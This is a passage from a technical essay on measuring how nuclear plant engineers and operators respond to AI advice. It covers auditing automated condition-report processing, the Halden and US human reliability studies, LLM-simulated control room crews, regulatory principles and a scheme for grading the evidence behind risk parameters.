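In *Automating 50.59s with AI (and some other Engineering tasks too)*, Fox, who runs Nuclearn, gives an example of the kind of error to look for. Fox asked a general-purpose LLM to screen a plant activity under the plant-change rule, 10 CFR 50.59. The model listed four screening questions, but according to Fox the industry guidance has only two. Even a careful reviewer who started from the model's answer could easily have assessed the wrong questions.

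Nuclearn's system divides the first stage of this work into more than 80 LLM calls and includes AI agents that check the analysis. Fox answers "Maybe" to the question of whether the result is rigorous enough. AI checks do not replace the human reviewer, as AiVA and o1-pro showed by making the same mistakes.

Fox also indicates that plants do roughly 100 simple applicability checks and ten screenings for every full evaluation, which is the hardest of the three for people. A log that sampled all this work at the same rate would contain very few full evaluations, so the plant should log every full evaluation and only a sample of the rest.

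This stage can provide wrong-follow and correct-override rates for engineers, the share of followed errors that reviewers catch, and any change in checking over the months. The rates would not apply to control room crews, who have less time. The trial should continue when a reviewer catches an error, because the review is meant to catch errors. It should stop if a wrong AI output gets past both the engineer and the reviewer into an approved document, if reviewers have been reading the AI's answer first, or if the supplier changes the model without telling the plant.

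### Auditing software that processes defect reports

Some tools go further and process condition reports without a person. *Why We Invested in Nuclearn*, by SJF Ventures, an investor in the company, claims that Nuclearn's software automated 87% of more than 38,000 condition reports at one unnamed operator. *Действующие ядерные реакторы США подключили к ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of the IEEE Spectrum article on AI at US plants, does not include the figure. It is best treated as marketing until the operator confirms it.

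SJF Ventures adds that the software saved more than 5,600 hours and was 99.95% accurate, but does not explain how the accuracy was measured. One of the software's tasks is to decide whether a report describes a failure that counts under the NRC's maintenance rule. If only one report in 200 did, software that never identified a failure would still be 99.5% accurate. EPRI's report, which Nuclearn itself wrote, warns against using raw accuracy for this reason.

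A blind audit would provide better evidence. For example, a plant could draw 600 automated decisions at random and mix them with ordinary work, so that reviewers do not know which reports the software has already processed. If they found six wrong decisions, the error rate would be 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 2.2%. Across the roughly 33,000 reports in SJF Ventures' claim, that interval would mean between 120 and 710 wrong decisions, compared with about 17 at an accuracy of 99.95%. To demonstrate that accuracy with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to check about 6,000 decisions without finding an error.

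The reviewers also make mistakes. EPRI puts the human error rate, from anecdotal experience, at 1% to 2% for highly important entries and at 25% or more for the codes plants use to spot trends. Reviewers who were wrong 1% of the time would disagree with perfect software about six times in 600. A separate panel therefore has to settle each disagreement without knowing which answer came from the software, and it should also check some of the cases where the reviewers and the software agreed. The claim in Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* that a report-sorting system "outperformed the human every time" likewise depends on who decided which answers were right.

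A random sample also contains few serious cases. If 1% of the automated reports described significant faults, a sample of 600 would include about six. Even if the software had handled all six correctly, it could be mishandling up to 39% of such reports. Auditors should draw extra cases from reports that mention safety equipment, then weight the results to match the full set.

None of this takes much staff time. If SJF Ventures' figures are right, the software saves about ten minutes per report, so re-reviewing 600 reports would take around 100 hours. EPRI recommends re-reviewing 5% to 10% of automated records in the long term, which would take 280 to 560 hours for 33,000 reports. It also recommends an emergency stop for the automation, for use if, for example, a retrained model performs worse than expected.

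The audit measures only how often the software is wrong. Some plants may already have data on how often people follow it, because they showed its suggestions to staff before automating anything. One plant operator, which EPRI calls Utility G, did this for about a year. Its software filled in the entries on each condition report, and the screening committee reviewed them. After that year, about 10% of reports began to bypass the committee.

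EPRI suggests measuring the software's accuracy by counting the entries that staff change. This would miss every error that staff accept. If the software got 4% of entries wrong and staff corrected half of them, the measured error rate would be only 2%. If Utility G kept both the original suggestions and the final entries, a blind re-review of a sample could identify which errors staff accepted and which they corrected. That would give a wrong-follow rate from real nuclear work, with no new trial and no risk to the plant.

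### Advice during low-consequence operation

Once the offline results are good enough, a plant can show operators the AI's advice on tasks where a wrong action does little harm and staff can reverse it, such as deciding which of several minor equipment alarms to investigate first. Procedures, alarms, staffing and peer checks should stay the same.

*Graded Autonomy Tiers*, a page on Nuclear AI Wiki, proposes three tiers of deployment: displays without recommendations, recommendations in normal operation, and recommendations in abnormal and emergency conditions. Normal operation is too broad a category for a first live trial, because a wrong action at full power can trip the reactor or leave an emergency pump unavailable. The plant should instead list each permitted task, and the adviser should switch itself off when the plant leaves normal operation.

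Live use can show how often operators follow wrong advice and reject right advice over months of real shifts. Alternating weeks with and without the adviser would provide a comparison and keep operators in practice at working without it. However, data accumulate slowly. If the adviser makes 1,000 recommendations a year and 1% are wrong, operators see only ten wrong ones. If they follow three of those, the estimated rate of following wrong advice is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65%. Ten plants with the same results would narrow the interval to about 21% to 40%, though it would be somewhat wider if responses within each plant are similar.

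The plant should set its limits before the trial begins. If it accepts an adviser that is wrong 1% of the time, it would expect two wrong recommendations in the first 200. Six or more would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, so six would be a reasonable point to stop. The trial should also stop at once if operators skip a procedure step or a peer check because of the advice, if the adviser comments on a task outside the permitted list, or if following wrong advice affects safety equipment.

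Success at this stage does not justify using the adviser in emergencies. In the wiki's plan, plants build experience at each tier before moving up, but months of good advice on minor alarms are little evidence of how well the adviser would diagnose a tube rupture. They could also make crews trust it too much when one happens. Crews who have used the adviser for months would be ideal participants in the next simulator study because they have formed habits that new users have not.

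### Security, staff trust and data sharing

A detailed log would be valuable to an attacker, since it would contain plant readings, equipment faults and examples of advice that misled people. Red Hot Cyber's *Nuclear power entirely in the hands of AI!* reports a warning from the research group AI Now that moving sensitive nuclear data to cloud services creates additional threats. The plant can keep the model and the log on its own computers. Nuclearn already advertises software that runs on a customer's premises and complies with Part 810, the US rules on exporting nuclear technology. Outside researchers seldom need the raw log, so the plant can give them counts instead.

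Staff may have a different reason to fear the log, since it records each person's judgement and how long it took. If managers used it to rank engineers, the engineers would have good reason to enter vague first judgements or copy the AI's answer. As in the simulator study, the log needs coded names and a written agreement that the results cannot affect anyone's position. Someone outside the management line should hold the key to the codes, and managers should see results only for groups large enough that no individual can be identified.

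Engineers need separate protection for honest reporting, since admitting to following bad advice means volunteering evidence of a mistake. The NRC's coding scheme already has codes for workers' unwillingness to raise concerns and for failures to prevent retaliation. A plant can promise not to punish anyone for a good-faith report about AI advice, but staff should know before the trial starts that the plant cannot promise secrecy, because some mistakes lead to events that it must report to the NRC.

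Owners have reasons to keep results private, including commercial advantage and the risk of extra attention from regulators. SJF Ventures argues that competitors have an incentive to share knowledge because an accident at one plant harms the whole industry, and it points to a non-profit council allied with Nuclearn that exists for this purpose. But SJF Ventures' best figures come from an operator it doesn't name, which suggests that the incentive has limits.

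Anonymity can also make sharing easier. EPRI's 2022 report describes the experience of eight utilities and a national laboratory, identified only by letters. An organization like EPRI could collect four counts from each plant for each type of task and model version: right recommendations shown, right ones rejected, wrong ones shown and wrong ones followed. These counts don't identify any person or piece of equipment, and they are enough to calculate the wrong-follow rate and the correct-override rate. The plants would first have to agree on what counts as a wrong recommendation, or the pooled rates would combine counts based on different definitions.

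## Testing reliability models against the data

A reliability model can match all the data used to build it and still be wrong about the next plant condition. Fitting a model means choosing its values so that it reproduces known results, while validating it means comparing its predictions with results that were not used to fit it.

Suppose 10 of 40 crews follow a wrong diagnosis when a radiation monitor is out of service, and an analyst sets a multiplier so that the model gives 25%. The match is guaranteed, so it is not evidence that the multiplier is right. If the unchanged model then predicts 45% for ruptures in two generators, and 18 of 40 new crews follow the wrong diagnosis, the model has passed a real test. The Bayesian update of SPAR-H described earlier was a form of fitting, and testing the updated values would require new runs.

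### The Halden study

NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* is the final report on the largest test of this kind. Fourteen licensed crews worked on Halden's full-scope simulator of a Westinghouse reactor. Thirteen teams from industry, regulators and research bodies predicted how the crews would perform, using methods that included SPAR-H, ATHEANA and several descendants of THERP. Each crew ran an easy and a complex version of two accidents, a tube rupture and a total loss of feedwater (the water supply to the steam generators). The four scenarios contained 15 human failure events.

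The organisers kept three groups apart. The crews knew nothing about the scenarios beforehand, Halden's staff analysed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions, and a separate group reviewed the predictions before seeing any crew results. *Lessons learned on benchmarking from the international human reliability analysis empirical study*, by Boring, Forester and colleagues, stresses that earlier benchmarks had mostly compared methods with each other. Agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are accurate, since they can all be wrong in the same way.

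The tube rupture results are directly relevant to the worked example. In the easy version, all 14 crews identified and isolated the ruptured generator. In the complex version, the radiation indications on the steam side had failed, and 7 of the 14 crews failed the same task. The 95% interval for that failure rate is about 23% to 77%. For the easy version, the true failure rate could be as high as 19%.

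These crews had no AI adviser, so the 50% is an unaided HEP for a condition in which an adviser might also go wrong. If crews that rejected wrong advice then failed half the time, P at a = 0.05 would rise from 0.0163 to about 0.033. But crews that fail this often alone also have the most to gain from an adviser. With an unaided HEP of 0.5 and a correct-override rate of 0.1, an adviser would reduce failures until its error rate reached 56%, even if crews followed 70% of its wrong advice.

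NRC reports that HEPs for the same event differed widely between methods, although every team had the same detailed descriptions. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* puts the spread of calculated and observed results at close to "three digits", which presumably means a factor of about a thousand. Several analyses gave HEPs that were too low for the hardest events. Some analysts had ignored diagnosis, while others had identified the right difficulties but not reflected them in the HEP.

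Many teams also ranked the events wrongly, more often for the tube ruptures than for the loss of feedwater. Some gave events of very different difficulty HEPs that were less than a factor of ten apart. Crews varied greatly in how they worked through the same procedures, and most methods do not model this variation explicitly.

The complex loss of feedwater shows why the test covered causes as well as numbers. Two of the three steam generator level indications had failed, which hid the signal to start "bleed and feed", a last resort in which the crew cools the reactor by pumping water in and letting steam and water out through relief valves. The crews had enough time if they noticed the signal, but they were absorbed in the procedure for restoring feedwater and did not question the levels, although trends were on display. An analyst who blamed time pressure would have been wrong about the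 cause even if the predicted HEP was right.

All the crews that missed the first deadline for bleed and feed started it later, before core damage. Most analysis teams applied THERP's dependence model, which assumes that one failure makes the next more likely, and their human error probabilities for the second action were too high. New information helped the crews recover, and correct advice from an AI adviser might do the same.

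### What the US study added

At Halden, only one method had more than one team, so the organisers could not easily separate the effect of a method from that of the people applying it. Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, addressed this by having nine teams apply four methods, with at least two teams per method. Four licensed crews ran three scenarios on a US plant's training simulator, although a simulator fault kept one crew from completing one scenario. The teams made predictions for five human failure events, and the runs supplied data on four of them.

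The predictions varied less than at Halden and mostly followed the observed order of difficulty. Forester and colleagues suggest this may be because the analysts had visited the plant, watched a crew in training and interviewed trainers, and because many already knew the Halden results. Four crews are too few to show that the HEPs were accurate.

Closer comparison showed that some of the agreement was superficial, because teams using the same method sometimes reached similar HEPs for different reasons. One team attributed most of the risk to diagnosis, for example, and another to carrying out the action. Teams also drew different conclusions from interviews with trainers. An adviser could make the diagnosis easier and leave the action unchanged, so models that divide the risk differently would give similar HEPs without an adviser and different ones with it.

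### A blind test for models of AI advice

A test of AI advice can keep the three groups separate, as Halden did. The modellers should receive everything an analyst would normally have, including the procedures, the displays, the adviser's error rate and the exact wording of its right and wrong recommendations. At least two teams should apply each model. Before the first test run, every team should deposit dated predictions of how often operators will follow wrong advice, how often they will err after rejecting advice, and the human error probability (HEP) in each scenario. These predictions should also include the scenarios' order of difficulty and the likely cause of failure.

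The researchers also need to hold back some scenarios and crews from model fitting. In the invented study of 40 crews with two wrong recommendations each, the modellers could fit their models to results from 20 crews facing scenarios A and B, then test them on the other 20 crews facing scenarios C and D. The new scenarios should differ in kind, for example with ruptures in two generators instead of a failed monitor. A few of the held-back crews should also run A or B. Otherwise, if a model failed, nobody could tell whether the new scenarios or the new crews were responsible.

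Testing whether a model ranks scenarios correctly is more informative with more scenarios, because random guessing would order two correctly half the time but four only once in 24 tries. Running the extra scenarios with single operators could cost less than using full crews. The observed order is also uncertain. If operators' true rates of following wrong advice were 20% in one scenario and 40% in another, 20 responses to each would put the two in the right order about nine times in ten. A model should therefore lose credit only for reversing differences that the data clearly establish.

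High error rates are much easier to test than low ones. If a model predicts that crews will follow wrong advice 5% of the time and 6 of 20 crews follow it, the model is almost certainly wrong, since a true rate of 5% would produce six or more only about three times in 10,000. But if none of the 20 follow it, the true rate could still be 14%, so the result would not confirm a prediction of 1%.

Modellers should predict the cause of crew errors by naming the reading that crews will miss or the reason they will give for accepting the AI's advice. Researchers who have not seen these predictions can then classify the recordings and interviews. A model that predicts the right error rate but the wrong cause is likely to fail when designers change the display.

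| What the model predicts | Example recorded before the runs | Result that would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Wrong advice misleads more crews in C than in D | 4 of 20 crews follow it in C and 12 of 20 in D |
| Size | The wrong-follow rate in D is 5% | 4 or more of 20 crews follow the advice, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time |
| Cause | Crews do not look at the water level | Most misled crews looked at the level and explained it away |
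| Effect of a change | Showing that the monitor has failed halves the wrong-follow rate | The rate does not fall, in a sample large enough to detect such a fall |

The modellers should say beforehand which of these results matters most, because a model tested in enough ways will fail something by chance. They should also compare the model with a simpler one that applies the average rate from A and B to every scenario. If the model does no better, its extra factors are not worth including in a PSA. A prediction of "between 1% and 90%" is very unlikely to fail, but it is too wide to help an analyst. If the modellers adjust a failed model to match C and D, those results become fitting data, and the next test needs new scenarios.

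Very few crews are needed to test some disagreements between models. Suppose an analyst measures the trust multiplier as 1.63 on the worked example's ordinary task and applies it to the rupture with failed radiation indications, where the unaided HEP is about 0.5. The multiplier predicts an HEP of about 0.82, while the event tree formula, with the same adviser and response rates, predicts 0.08. In ten runs, that means about eight failures under the multiplier and about one under the formula. The analyst would reject the multiplier if there were four or fewer failures, and the formula with those response rates if there were five or more. The formula's prediction could fail if, for example, crews rejected right advice far more often when they had no radiation reading to confirm it.

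### Simulated operators

Licensed crews are scarce, and some new reactor designs have hardly any experienced operators. Several researchers have therefore proposed simulating the operator, which would allow thousands of runs, including some in control rooms that nobody has built.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Cognitive-Mechanistic Human Reliability Analysis Framework*, used ACT-R, a psychological model of how long people take to recall a fact, choose a rule or press a button. They programmed it to carry out procedures for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. They then compared its timings with those of three graduate students on a full-scale replica of the control room, in three experiments of 5, 5 and 12 trials.

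The average times matched well, but the simulated operator was far too consistent. One procedure took the students 17.35 seconds on average and the simulated operator 17.39, but the variance was 2.34 for the students and 0.04 for the simulated operator. If the time limit were 19 seconds and the times were normally distributed, the students would run out of time in about 14% of trials and the simulated operator practically never. Matching the average is therefore a poor test of a model meant to estimate Pt, the probability of running out of time.

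Errors were "seldom observed" in these procedures, so the comparison tested only timing. The framework also trains a neural network on 40 simulated trials to generate more data. The generated trials enlarge the data set but add no information about people, so an analyst who counted them as observations would get a falsely narrow interval.

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong et al., 2026) describes a later design that runs a similar "cognitive twin" alongside the real operator. The system combines the twin's predictions with a live estimate of the HEP, and restricts the AI's recommendations when the risk is too high. It also diagnoses the initiating event automatically, which the paper claims eliminates human errors in manual diagnosis. However, this claim doesn't account for operators who follow a wrong automatic diagnosis. The safety limit also depends on the accuracy of the HEP estimate, so the twin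 needs validation before a plant uses it to control advice.

Language models can also play a whole crew. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *TEAM-SimHRA*, gave three agents, all running DeepSeek-V3.2, the roles of real people at Three Mile Island in 1979 and at Chernobyl in 1986. The program fed the agents plant events on the historical timetable, and each agent read the whole conversation before replying. Another agent then scored the transcript for features such as the delay before a correct diagnosis, the suppression of doubts and the share of incorrect procedural decisions.

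A run passed if it met every historical criterion for its accident. The pass rates were 43.5% for Three Mile Island (10 of 23 runs) and 52.6% for Chernobyl (10 of 19). These rates exclude eight runs whose scores the program could not read. In the successful Three Mile Island runs, the simulated crew took an average of 134.8 minutes to diagnose the accident correctly, compared with 138 minutes in the real accident. Xiao and colleagues attribute every failed run to unstable scoring of procedural errors, which ranged from 0% to 100%, and regard the pass rates as lower limits on the simulation's realism.

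The close match on delay is much weaker evidence than it looks, because a hidden moderator privately corrected agents that departed from history, including those that recovered too early or abandoned the wrong diagnosis too soon. In pilot runs without the moderator, agents reached the right diagnosis substantially earlier than the real operators had. Each round also represented about ten minutes, so the simulation was too coarse to establish agreement to within about three minutes. A new reactor has no accident history for a moderator to enforce, so its simulated crew would probably be too good at diagnosis.

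DeepSeek-V3.2 may also have learned about both accidents in training, since they are among the industry's most widely described. The agents could then be repeating what happened, or using hindsight to avoid the same mistakes. The paper lists its reliance on a single language model as a limitation, but doesn't mention this problem. Removing the names and changing the plant details would help, but the sequence of events might still be recognisable.

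Two accidents are also the wrong kind of data for estimating an HEP, because both crews failed. A simulation in which every crew suppressed doubts and fixed on the wrong diagnosis would match much of that history but could not predict how often crews fail. A better test would be whether the simulation reproduces the Halden pattern, in which no crews failed in the easy tube rupture and about half failed in the complex one. Those results have been public for years, so researchers should use unpublished runs.

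Simulations may also misestimate how often crews follow wrong AI advice. If the same language model plays both the crew and the adviser, the simulated crew may be unusually likely to accept the adviser's mistakes, which would make the wrong-follow rate too high. A more capable model in the crew's role might catch errors that tired operators would miss, which would make the rate too low. Only a comparison with human crews can show whether the simulated rate is too high or too low.

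Validating simulated operators therefore still requires human data. Xiao and colleagues (2025) note that IDAC, an older simulation of control room crews, had to be adjusted to represent novices rather than experts. Simulated operators are already useful for finding confusing displays and choosing scenarios worth testing on crews. Once a simulation has predicted the results of held-back human runs, analysts could also use it to estimate error rates for conditions between those that crews have faced. Using it for a different control room or a different kind of adviser would require another human test.

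### One system or two

The formula for P treats the adviser and the crew as separate parts, each with its own error rates. Bye asks whether analysts can assess the AI on its own or have to analyse the human and the AI as one system, but he does not explicitly answer. He thinks human-centred HRA methods still work, which favours separate analysis, but he also demands that developers validate the total system with its users, which favours joint analysis.

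Separate analysis is cheaper and easier to update. Engineers can run thousands of cases without a crew, and after a change they can see which part got worse. It works best for what Bye calls a confined system, one with limited inputs and outputs. His example is a machine-learning controller that maintains the level in a chemical plant's tank. Developers can test it over its intended range, and a separate safety system can respond if it fails.

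An adviser that answers questions in ordinary language is much harder to model separately from the crew, because the crew's question affects the answer and the wording of the answer affects the crew. The rate at which crews follow wrong advice can also change with the adviser's error rate, and both may rise in the same hard cases. Analysis of the crew and adviser together captures these effects, but a single failure rate for the whole team would not show whether to improve the AI, the display or the training, and it would apply only to the combination tested.

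The best approach is to keep separate branches in the PSA and use joint runs to check them. Suppose the separate measurements imply that 15% of crews, or six out of 40, will fail in a set of hard scenarios. If 12 fail, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, the model is missing something in the interaction, and the analyst should find out what it is before using the PSA result. If about six fail, the separate analysis is probably adequate for those conditions.

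### What regulators ask for

In 2024, the nuclear regulators of the UK, the US and Canada published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. They advise developers to consider the consequences of a failure, the AI's degree of autonomy, and human and organisational factors. An AI adviser has little formal autonomy because an operator makes every decision, but if crews follow 90% of its wrong advice, it has far more influence over the plant than its role suggests. A measured wrong-follow rate would therefore help a regulator judge how much scrutiny an adviser needs.

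The Nuclear Energy Agency has used a "sandbox" exercise called RegLab to discuss AI, and Bye cites its 2026 final report as a sign that even regulators now engage with the technology. Participants in the agency's work on AI insisted on diverse and redundant barriers. A crew is such a barrier only to the extent that it rejects wrong advice, so how often crews do this has to be measured.

The EU's AI Act raises a similar problem. It requires human oversight of some systems, and Bye asks how anyone can tell when a plant has met the requirement. "Can there be human oversight without human insight?" he writes. A practical test would be whether crews reject wrong advice often enough and for the right reasons, which a signature on each recommendation would not show.

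One session at the NRC's annual conference in March 2026 included the proposition that AI and autonomous technologies "redefine operational boundaries". This is not regulatory guidance, and Bye rejects it. He wants plants to define the boundaries first and then set requirements for each according to its risk, while keeping existing standards of safety and reliability.

No HRA method in the Halden study was consistently pessimistic or optimistic, so regulators have to be careful with methods that are assumed to be conservative. NRC says regulatory applications frequently assume that a particular method gives pessimistic values and can therefore be used for screening. An applicant who used such a method to estimate the effect of AI advice would still have to show that the result was pessimistic for that task.

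### Grading a parameter

A PSA reader who sees "0.3" cannot tell whether the number was guessed or measured. One remedy is to print a grade beside every parameter. The four grades proposed here rate the evidence for a value, so a high error rate can have a high grade.

| Grade | Evidence required | Reasonable use | What sends it back a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Illustrative | None beyond a stated assumption | Checking how the model works | It is already the lowest grade |
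| 2. Borrowed | A study of other people or tasks that counted the same kind of error, with every adjustment and the resulting range written down | Screening an adviser and choosing the next study | A correction to the study, or a change in the planned adviser that makes the comparison unsuitable |
| 3. Simulator-based | Counts of errors and opportunities from licensed crews, for a defined task and version of the adviser | A PSA value for the tested conditions | A new model or display that changes the advice, revised procedures, or crews with different training |
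| 4. Supported by operation | A simulator-based value, with plant records or repeat tests of experienced users that agree with it | Continued use, with regular checks | Conflicting plant data, a lapse in the checks, or any of the changes listed for grade 3 |

The 50% failure rate from the complex Halden rupture scenario is a simulator-based value for those crews and that task. An analyst who applied it to a different control room would have to label it borrowed. Similarly, a model's estimate for an untested scenario can have grade 3 only if the model has correctly predicted held-back results from similar scenarios. Values from simulated operators stay at grade 1 until the simulation has correctly predicted held-back results from human crews.

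A change downgrades only the parameters that need retesting. If the display changes, for example, the old wrong-follow rate would still be useful as borrowed evidence, because it describes the same crews with a similar adviser. Retesting could restore the higher grade. A larger change, such as moving from a single diagnosis to an open-ended conversation, could justify lowering the grade by two steps.

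Grade 4 needs a special rule for emergencies, because tube ruptures are too rare for plant records to confirm how crews respond to advice during one. A plant could instead retest crews in the simulator after they have used the adviser for several months, and check that their wrong-follow rate still matches the original study. Without these retests, the rate should stay at grade 3, no matter how many years the plant has used the adviser.

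The PSA result should take the grade of the lowest-graded parameter that could change the decision. If the adviser's error rate has grade 3 and the wrong-follow rate has grade 1, testing the adviser on more simulated cases will not raise the result's grade. An illustrative value is acceptable if the decision would be the same across the value's whole plausible range, but the analyst has to show the calculation.
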